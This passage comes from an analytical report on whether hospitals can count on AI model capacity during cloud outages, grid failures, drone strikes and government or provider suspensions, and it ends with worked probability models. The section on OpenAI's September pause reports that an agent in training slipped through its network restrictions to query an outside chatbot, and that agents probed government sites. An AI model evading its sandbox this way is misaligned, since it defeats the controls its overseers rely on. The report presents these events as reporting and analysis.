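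| 5:28 am | Some new machines start, but a backlog soon delays their network connections |
| 10:36 am | New machines connect normally, though AWS still limits requests |
| 1:50 pm | Customers can start machines without restrictions |

Machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. AWS's account doesn't discuss reservations, but a reserved machine that was switched off would have had to start through the same broken system. If the hospital had reserved a standby server and left it off to save money, it would probably have had to wait at least until the next morning to use it. A running standby server would have been much more useful, although other AWS services it relied on could still have failed.

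Automatic failover made part of the outage worse. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, test each machine and stop using any that fail. Some new machines failed these tests only because their network connections were delayed. Their results alternated between failing and passing, so the system kept withdrawing working capacity until engineers turned off the failover at 9:36 am.

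AWS also had to prioritize work in Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. It delayed background jobs to protect requests that needed an immediate answer. That is reasonable, but the hospital's log analysis could easily count as a background job.

Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies during the outage, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. But some customers outside the region couldn't sign in to AWS, and customers couldn't open support cases until 2:40 am. AWS had moved its support site to another region as planned, but faulty account data locked legitimate users out. Five of the six major events that AWS lists between November 2020 and October 2025 were in Northern Virginia, so it is a poor place to keep both a system and its backup.

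### When users move to another service

An outage at one provider can also overload its competitors. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT was down for several hours, and Claude and Perplexity also failed that morning, US time. The news site TechCrunch suggested that people locked out of ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two. This is plausible, because ChatGPT had so many more users that even a small fraction of them would have been a large surge for a smaller service, but the suggestion was based on timing. Confirming it would have required traffic figures from Anthropic or Perplexity that showed a jump just after ChatGPT failed and errors only after the jump.

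A similar overlap on 3 September 2026 is better documented. Claude and Grok began failing within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 am Eastern time, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43. All three were down at the same time for 93 minutes, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026).

Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI blamed its Memphis computing centre and apologised to partners it did not name. Anthropic is one of SpaceXAI's largest customers there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses all of one Memphis site, and its *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic shares another with SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor. But Anthropic attributed its outage only to infrastructure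 problems and did not mention Memphis.

ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect to the others. OpenAI blamed a routing error. Some press coverage instead blamed Microsoft's East US cloud region, but Notebookcheck found no outage there in Microsoft's outage history. Users leaving Claude and Grok are less likely to have overloaded ChatGPT than the reverse, because ChatGPT is so much larger. Complaints on Downdetector, a site that collects reports of outages, peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, about 1,400 for Claude and about 1,200 for Grok.

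Anthropic listed its API among the affected products, so the outage reached paying businesses as well as people using the websites. The incident notes don't show whether customers with reserved capacity did any better. Google's Gemini had no confirmed widespread outage, although some users complained. A hospital that had already set up Gemini as its backup could probably have kept working, but switching from Claude to Grok would not have helped. Ticong recommends testing the backup in advance by removing the main model from a workflow and checking that staff can finish the task without asking for new access or rewriting their prompts.

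The evidence is much stronger that moving traffic within a single company can bring down a service. Microsoft runs two separate systems of gateway servers, which connect users to Microsoft 365, so that one can take over from the other. On 12 November 2026 it moved Teams traffic to the gateways that also handled email, and email failed about 15 hours later.

The extra traffic caused the outage only in combination with a hidden defect. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that nearly 14 percent of the gateway capacity was out of service, and that a fix first deployed in July had introduced the defect, which made servers freeze under heavy load. The defect appeared when North American traffic reached its daily peak. In its incident report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) describes each of the other conditions as normal and says they would not have caused a disruption without the defect.

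During a global Microsoft outage, the system sent traffic from frozen gateway servers to the remaining ones, and they froze too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80 percent of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed the servers that engineers brought back, and it took almost 24 hours to end the main disruption. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for reading Microsoft 365 data also returned errors. An AI model can therefore be working while a hospital loses access to the emails and calendars it wanted the model to use.

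A safeguard that should have contained the Outlook outage did not work. Microsoft now plans to divide the gateways into smaller zones and change how Teams traffic fails over, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Competing AI companies could similarly limit how quickly they accept new traffic when a rival goes down. This would protect existing customers but turn away people who had waited until the emergency to look for a backup.

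### Data centres and the power grid

Northern Virginia also has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and many of them depend on the same transmission lines. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service, which caused six brief voltage drops in 82 seconds.

Each voltage drop lasted less than a tenth of a second, but data centres have batteries that take over when the voltage falls. Many of their power systems also count disturbances and, after three within a minute, typically switch the building to its own supply until someone reconnects it by hand. About 60 data centres left the grid almost together, and demand fell by roughly 1,500 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Grid voltage and frequency rose, and operators had to bring them back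 under control.

The backup power worked, and the event caused no widely reported loss of cloud services, so customers' reserved machines almost certainly stayed on. The danger was to the grid, because power companies plan much more for suddenly losing a large power station than for suddenly losing that much demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated and warned that the risk would grow as more large data centres connected. If a larger group of them disconnected at a bad moment, they could help cause a wider blackout that would leave them all dependent on their own fuel.

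In Texas, the concern is a shortage of electricity. During a winter storm in February 2021, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts of demand, and millions of homes lost power, some for days. Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, partly because so many large data centres were applying to connect to the grid.

The law covers sites that use 75 megawatts or more. Colossus 2 in Memphis uses about 946 megawatts for its computers alone, so the largest AI sites are far above the threshold. When ERCOT orders blackouts, utilities must be able to cut off large sites that connected after 2025. If a large site has enough backup generation, ERCOT can also order it in an emergency to switch to that generation or use less power. A separate programme pays sites that volunteer to reduce demand when given at least 24 hours' notice.

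Texas utilities try to keep hospitals supplied during blackouts, but they don't extend this protection to the distant data centre running a hospital's AI model. A hospital could still have power but lose its AI security tools because a utility had cut power to the data centre. If several AI companies had sites in Texas, a single order to cut power could reduce the capacity of all of them.

A provider could interrupt its own training runs to keep serving customers on the remaining power, or serve them from its sites in other states. On-site generation would also help until the fuel ran out. Diesel tanks often hold enough for only a day or two, and in a winter storm every data centre in the area might need a delivery at the same time. SpaceXAI has gas turbines just across the state border from Colossus 2, but a site that relies on gas could still lose power if the pipeline failed.

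### Drone strikes in the Gulf

Backup batteries and generators offer little protection against a physical attack. After the Iranian attacks of 1 March 2026, AWS reported that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged its infrastructure. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and in some cases water used to fight the fires caused further damage, according to TechRepublic's *AWS Data Centers Hit* (2026). The attacks affected services including banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

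AWS advised customers to "take action now to migrate" to other regions, using backups stored elsewhere, according to W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*. It expected a long recovery (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026) reports that AWS prioritized restoring core services and the tools customers needed to copy their data and leave. That was probably the best use of its staff, since customers who left no longer needed the damaged sites.

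A reservation would have been little help with the move. AWS reserves capacity in a specific zone within a region, so a customer with reserved machines in the UAE had no claim on machines in Europe and would have had to compete for them with everyone else who was leaving. That may have been manageable in March because AWS's Gulf regions are small compared with its total capacity. If customers had to leave Northern Virginia, the other American regions might well fill up.

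The strikes also show that a backup in a nearby country can be too close. AWS's Bahrain region is separate from its UAE region, which is normally good protection against a fire or a software fault, but it did not protect customers from a war that reached both countries. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, while AWS was still helping customers move, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). A customer who had moved to Europe after the first attack would have avoided the second disruption. But a hospital or bank may need a regulator's permission to store its records abroad, and should request it before a war starts.

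### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of outages in November 2026 led many people to suspect AI. In the days around Microsoft's failure, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States, several large banks had problems, and an internal communications system failed at the National Security Agency. Downdetector received nearly 6 million American complaints in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five would be typical.

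Published accounts of the largest failures don't support the explanation that AI systems were generating more traffic than older computers could handle. Zvi's newsletter listed this explanation, "AI overloaded the system", among those being offered for that month's incidents. The FAA had a flood of traffic, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, but it traced the likely sources to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas. A contractor had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The FAA also denied that its new AI planning system was involved (The Blaze's *You’ll never guess what caused the biggest FAA ground stop since 9/11* (2026)). Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause of its outage, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step,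 how its major global outage happened* (2026).

There is better evidence for hurried patching as a cause, although much of it is second-hand. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team said badly installed patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed an internal software bug, which may or may not have come from a patch. Microsoft's case fits the theory poorly because, although a fix did introduce the defect, the company had released the fix gradually over several weeks and used it for more than three months without trouble.

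Companies are under pressure to patch. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026). Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak add to this work because every flaw they find needs a patch, which can itself break something. A team could reduce the risk by starting with flaws that attackers are already using. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, although attackers could begin using others at any time.

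Some experts think the disruption from patching is worth it. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects discoveries to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems, and compared patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack. His argument is persuasive for one company that can choose when to patch, but harder to apply when everyone has to patch the same flaw on the same day. On 21 October, after AI systems had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, the US cybersecurity agency told organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that banks, airlines, telecoms companies and government services were among those affected. A hospital that hadn't tested the patch would have had to choose between leaving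 its patient website exposed and switching it off, while many of the people who could help were busy with the same flaws.

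## Suspension of service by the provider or a government

Customers can lose access to a model they pay for even when the data centre is undamaged, powered and connected, because the provider or a government has decided to stop the model or bar those customers from using it. The table shows four forms this can take. The notice periods come from the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and from the providers' 2025 standard terms, so a negotiated contract could provide longer notice.

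| Form | Who decides | Notice | Does a reservation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pause | The provider | Reasonable efforts, or none in an emergency | Only if the customer can use it on another model |
| Legal order | A government | About 90 minutes for Anthropic in June, none for its customers | Only if the customer can use it on another model |
| Restriction by customer or country | A government or the provider | No fixed period | No, because the customer must first be eligible |
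| Commercial cut-off | Either side | 30 days from Anthropic; OpenAI mainly needs a breach or insolvency | Yes, if the contract fixes a term |

A reservation settles how much of a working service the customer gets, but it can't oblige a provider to break the law.

### The order against Fable 5

Three days after Anthropic began offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent it an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters to notify a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. It can send them confidentially, and they take effect immediately.

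The letter required a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could use either model. It applied "until further notice" (quoted in News Times, 2026), so even a customer who had seen it could not have known whether to wait or switch. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane. The R Street Institute reports that Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide by midnight.

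| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The letter arrives, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 23 June | Legion, a legal technology start-up, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce allows more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platforms |

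Spencer Fane counts 18 days of suspension, up to the withdrawal of the controls, while McCann counts 19, up to the day Fable 5 came back.

The two sides disagree about how it started. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the government first asked Anthropic to either fix the flaw Amazon had found or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he describes the flaw as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

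Anthropic later tested other models on the same task. Several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one demonstration attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government has not published an analysis that would let outsiders compare its account with Anthropic's. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

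### Whether the order was lawful

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. One rule that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals.

It is harder to say whether answering a prompt counts as an export. Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, not the weights. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. According to the essay, that argument would probably fail, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable form as this kind of export, even though an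 expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein finds the order more plausible. He suggests that some answers could be controlled technology if they contain information someone needs to build tools for cyberattacks. That would support blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate them from the rest.

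Even a strong legal case would probably have been too slow to help the hospital during its attack. Legion sued 11 days into the suspension, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

### Who lost access, and what they had left

Switching the models off for everyone may have cut off part of the government. The National Security Agency, whose analysts had been testing Mythos, reportedly lost access during the dispute, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter, unlike a review of a licence application, doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. A wider review might have identified agencies that relied on the models, but it would also have delayed the order.

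The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could keep researchers from the model they need to repair. Commerce restored the employees' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

Anthropic's older models were good substitutes for routine security work, since the company's tests suggest they could do the task that had worried the government. The few organisations with Mythos 5 lost more, as Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

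Such an order could probably cause more disruption than it did in June, because few customers can have rebuilt their work around a model in three days. If a government withdrew a model that hospitals had used for a year, the hospitals would have to rewrite prompts, retest software and perhaps obtain new security approvals while the attack continued.

### How it ended

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of US companies and agencies, including their foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable 5, so for a few days the public could not use that model, even though it had more safeguards than the Mythos 5 model available to approved organisations. This difference in access makes sense if the main concern was who might use the models.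 Foreign governments and companies still did not know when they would get either model, and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington.

Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained its new filter and promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence if "circumstances change" or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

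The suspension also exposed a gap in customers' contracts. According to Spencer Fane, short failures earn service credits and very long ones might let a customer end the contract, but this suspension fell in between. A hospital paying $36,000 a month for reserved capacity would have paid about $22,800 for the 19 days it could not use the model. The firm suggests clauses that reduce the fee, require the provider to help the customer move to another model and eventually let the customer leave. It also recommends that customers demand prompt notice of any threatened order. In June, customers could have had only an hour or two of notice before the shutdown, unless Anthropic had told them about the earlier request that Sacks describes.

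### Customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder restriction two weeks later. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Hashim, citing The Information, reports that Sam Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, reportedly made the decision because of the same cyber risks that had worried officials about Fable 5.

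The restrictions ended within two weeks, and OpenAI confirmed that the model would become generally available on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). An executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. But Lutnick had just said publicly that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary process. Companies will find it hard to refuse a request from officials who can send them a letter like the one Anthropic received.

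The two cases affected customers very differently. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, existing models kept running, so nobody lost a working tool. OpenAI still objected that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users. A defender can at least plan around a delay by not relying on a model until it has been generally available for some time.

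### OpenAI's September pause

A provider can also stop its models without being ordered to. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions through it to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting the model act through software, such as by executing code or searching files. The hospital's security team would use the model this way.

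Read literally, the pause in inference described in OpenAI's September statement includes requests from paying customers. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI had described a pause limited to inference "in research clusters", and the September statement had no such limit. But OpenAI listed inference alongside training and evaluation, and it was explaining a failure in a training system. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also describes a pause in training. OpenAI probably stopped only its own research use and kept serving customers, though the wording doesn't rule out a wider pause.

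Before ending the pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further by attacking it. It said it would never resume training the model involved. By November OpenAI was offering a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved defenders, so any interruption to that kind of service was over by then. This doesn't show when the research runs restarted.

Provider pauses can come with almost no warning. Under monitoring rules it described in August, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. When OpenAI paused that training run in September, it did not stop automatically, and staff took about two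 and a half hours to stop it by hand.

If a provider applied the same rule to customers, it could cut off the hospital within an hour because the hospital's investigation looked like an attack. The monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers, so a provider that monitored everything this way could do about a sixth less work with the same number of chips.

### When a dispute ends supply

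Some suspensions have little to do with a dangerous model. In March 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a clash over military use of Claude. The government generally reserves that label for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged it in two courts. An appeals court refused to pause the label while the case continued, but a federal judge in the other case paused it, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

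In this case the customer left the supplier, and the Pentagon's progress in replacing Anthropic gives a rough idea of how long switching takes. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by mid-June, about three months after the break, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The Pentagon also said it would no longer depend on one AI provider. Although a hospital has far fewer systems to move, it also has far fewer people to do the work.

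In August 2026, after SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. That gave Cursor about eleven weeks to move to another supplier, much longer than 90 minutes but less time than the Pentagon had needed for two-thirds of its work. A company that competes with its provider, or might be bought by one of the provider's competitors, should ask for a longer notice period when it signs the contract.

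### Keeping defenders supplied

A government that finds a model is helping attackers has good reason to act quickly, because a long notice period would give attackers as much time to use the model as it gave customers to leave. Hashim thinks it is good that the government acts at all, even though it lacks defined standards. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, under a transparent process set out in law.

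But Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode and one of the executives who signed the letter about Fable 5, told Roytburg that taking the models offline hurts defenders along with attackers. Suspending a model protects the public very little if attackers can do the same harm with weaker ones. If no other model can do that harm, the suspension protects more people, but defenders also lose a tool they can't replace.

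The simplest remedy is to exempt an older model from suspension, and in June customers had one by default. The chips that had run Fable 5 could probably run Opus 4.8 instead, so capacity need not have been a serious problem. But Anthropic's argument about equivalent models also weakens the case for an exemption. If Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws, a government that considers the skill dangerous has a reason to stop that model too. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. Defenders would be safer with an advance written commitment that names the exempt version and the evidence required to suspend it.

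A **narrower suspension** needs a dividing line that the provider can enforce within hours. Nationality failed as a dividing line because Anthropic could not check it. Blocking the one dangerous technique worked much better, but the new filter took more than two weeks to reach the public and also stops some legitimate work. Anthropic is drafting a scale with several partners to rate such flaws on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. Officials could reserve a full shutdown for flaws that rate highly on all four. Providers would benefit from low ratings, so an independent body would have to check them.

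Access for **approved defenders** fits the most powerful models best. In June, Commerce took two weeks to allow such access. With a list of approved organisations already in place, those organisations might have lost Mythos 5 for only a few hours. Much of the preparation is now done. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, the September successor, is again limited to vetted partners. Anthropic also already reviews applications for its most sensitive access level with the government, and a suspension order could exempt organisations that have passed that review.

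But vetting can go wrong. According to Semafor, US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China. A list of approved users drawn up in Washington would also tend to favour large American institutions. A small hospital might do better to go through an approved incident-response company, which could use the model on behalf of many victims.

Congress could write such exemptions into law. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would bar the rest of the government, including the president, from doing so, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. That restriction would not have stopped the June letter, because the commerce secretary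 sent it. The requirement that the risk be imminent and catastrophic might have stopped it, if that requirement also applied to export controls. The government could not have met the requirement on Anthropic's account of the flaw, but might have on Sacks's.

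## Estimating how much promised capacity a crisis would leave

A contract or a law can settle who is entitled to capacity in an emergency, but the hospital also needs to know how much would be available. Four short calculations can help estimate whether a provider has sold too much capacity, how often two providers would fail at the same time, whether the remaining providers could take over the work, and how likely a provider is to keep a promise in a crisis. Inputs without a cited source are illustrative.

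### Selling more capacity than exists

Suppose a provider sells 100 equal reservations and has the capacity to serve 70 of them at once. On any day, each customer uses its reservation with probability *p*, independently of the others. There is a shortage if more than 70 customers use theirs, and the binomial formula gives the chance of that:

P(shortage) = the sum, for *k* from 71 to 100, of C(100, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*)

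Here C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* customers out of 100. If *p* is 0.5, the chance of a shortage is about 1.6 in 100,000, or one day in 170 years.

Now suppose that 2 percent of days are crises, when each customer uses its reservation with probability 0.9. A shortage on those days is almost certain, so the provider runs short on about seven days a year. Its average use rises only from 50 percent to 50.8 percent. If the crisis days came as a single two-week stretch every two years, the provider could go well over a year without a shortage.

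| Chance that each customer uses its reservation | Chance of a shortage that day |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0016% |
| 0.6 | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 99% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.999% |

To learn from this table, the provider only has to judge whether more than about 70 percent of its customers would use their reservations in a crisis. More than that probably would if they bought the capacity to defend themselves against cyberattacks.

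A shortage can still be mild. If 90 customers ask for capacity and the provider divides it equally, each gets 78 percent of its reservation, which might be enough for the hospital to keep working. If the provider instead serves customers in order of arrival, the last 20 get nothing. To keep the chance of a shortage on a crisis day below 1 percent, the provider would need capacity for 96 customers, 37 percent more than it has. The extra machines would sit idle on ordinary days unless the provider used them for work it could interrupt.

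Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has oversold its Guaranteed Capacity, because OpenAI hasn't published how much capacity it has set aside for the product or how much it has promised customers in total. A buyer could ask for both numbers before signing.

### Two providers down at once

If two providers are each down 1 percent of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Reliability engineers distrust this kind of multiplication, because one cause can disable a machine and its backup together. The textbook *Risk Assessment* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, uses the *beta-factor model* to allow for this. Beta (β) is the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause. If *Q* is the fraction of time each provider is down, then approximately

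P(both down) = β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

The first term covers failures from shared causes, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. With *Q* at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.11 percent, which is roughly nine and a half hours a year. This is about eleven times what it would be if all failures were independent, and shared causes account for nearly all of it.

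In this model a shared cause stops every provider, so adding a third one reduces the time without any service only to about 8.8 hours. Keeping two providers but halving β to 0.05 reduces it to 5.2 hours. The hospital would therefore gain more from a backup with different suppliers than from a third contract. The model exaggerates this advantage somewhat, because a real shared cause might stop only two of three providers. Engineers use versions with more parameters for such cases, but those need more data.

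The status-page data that Chu and colleagues collected up to August 2024 allow rough estimates of β. Anthropic's API had an outage on 24 of the 29 days when the Claude website did, which implies a β of about 0.9. ChatGPT and Claude both had outages on seven days, which implies that about 16 percent of Claude's outage days had a shared cause. The same estimate for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs is zero. These estimates are uncertain because the counts are small and two outages on the same day may have been hours apart.

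They may also be out of date. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports figures from the network-testing company Ookla, which counted the days when user complaints about a service exceeded ten times their usual level. Across four AI apps, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. A planner who took *Q* from the 2024 data would probably have been far too optimistic about Claude.

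Estimating β also requires deciding which failures had the same cause. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), public information was not enough to tell whether the overlapping outages of 3 September 2026 shared one. Even the 93-minute overlap is uncertain, because OpenAI applied a fix after 34 minutes and later recorded a second period of errors. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says the coding tool Cursor blamed its own problems that day on Claude and Grok, so a customer who had counted Cursor as a third, independent provider would have been wrong.

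### Room to take over the work

Backups that stay up also need enough spare capacity. Suppose *n* equal providers each run at a load *u*, measured as a fraction of capacity, and *f* of them fail. If all the work moves to the survivors and spreads evenly, each survivor's load becomes

*n* × *u* / (*n* − *f*)

If three equal-sized providers each run at 80 percent load and one fails, the other two would have to run at 120 percent to take on its work, so a sixth of the total work could not be done. For the remaining providers to handle all the work after *f* of *n* fail, the load beforehand must be no more than (*n* − *f*) / *n*. With one failure, the limit is 50 percent for two providers, 67 percent for three and 75 percent for four.

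Those limits assume that demand stays normal. If the event that stops one provider also raises everyone's demand by half, the limit for three providers drops from 67 to 44 percent. The limit is also lower if the provider that fails is larger than the others. If it has 60 percent of the market's capacity, the others can carry the whole load only if total use was below 40 percent of capacity.

A provider can also free capacity by pausing its own research. If interruptible training made up 30 of the 80 percentage points in use, pausing it at all three providers would lower each one's load to 50 percent of capacity. If one provider then failed, the other two could carry all the remaining work at 75 percent each.

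Work also moves between providers less smoothly than the formula assumes. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested software that switches conversations from one AI provider to another. When they made many conversations fail over at once, programs that retried at fixed intervals flooded the backup provider with requests and locked themselves out. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a simulation of this problem with 100 simultaneous failovers to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If all 100 retry every second, they send 6,000 requests a minute, 400 times the limit. Even in an orderly queue, the last request would wait almost seven minutes.

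Pandey and Singh solved the lockout by making each program wait longer after every failed attempt, plus a random delay so that the programs didn't all retry at once. They work for Metriqual, which sells this kind of software, but they published their test so that others can run it. The hospital should also check the request limit on its backup account, since a limit that suits occasional use could make the backup nearly useless during an attack.

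### Following one promise through a crisis

The hospital gets its reserved capacity only if several things all go right. Suppose there are four: the data centre has power, the supplier delivers the machines, nobody suspends the model, and the provider gives the hospital priority over other customers. The chance of delivery in a crisis is

P(power | crisis)
× P(supplier delivers | crisis, power)
× P(no suspension | crisis, power, supplier delivers)
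× P(priority | crisis, power, supplier delivers, no suspension)

The vertical bar means "given". With values of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the chance is 0.48. Although each link looks fairly reliable, the hospital is slightly more likely than not to get less than its full reservation.

Every probability must be conditional on the crisis, because normal operations are a poor guide to some of the links. On a quiet day nobody needs priority, so nearly every request succeeds. A planner who multiplied 0.999, 0.995, 0.998 and 0.99 from normal operations would get 98 percent. OpenAI also notes on its status page that its availability figures combine all service tiers and models, and that one customer's experience may differ (OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025)).

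Each probability must also be conditional on the earlier links, because success at one link can change the odds at the next. Suppose the hospital would get priority in 85 percent of all crises. If the model stays available when its competitors are suspended, their customers will all want to use it, and the chance of priority might drop to 70 percent. Using 85 percent would then give an overall estimate of 58 percent instead of 48. The estimate can also be too low. If power cuts cause most of the supplier's failures, multiplying the overall chances of power and of delivery counts the power cuts twice.

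The 48 percent is the chance of receiving everything. Suppose that without priority the hospital still gets 30 percent of its reserved 200,000 tokens a minute. It then has a 48 percent chance of full service, a 21 percent chance of 60,000 tokens and a 32 percent chance of nothing (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). The average is about 108,000 tokens, but none of the three outcomes is close to that, so the hospital should work out what it could do with 60,000 tokens and with none, rather than plan for the average.

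The hospital can also use the chain to decide where to spend money. Raising the chance of priority from 0.7 to 0.9, perhaps through a better contract, would raise the overall chance from 48 to 62 percent. Making the power supply perfectly reliable would raise it only to 50 percent. Adding an independent second provider with the same odds would give the hospital a 73 percent chance of full service from at least one of them. But if the second provider failed in four out of five crises in which the first failed, that chance would be only 58 percent.

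### Measuring wrong-way risk

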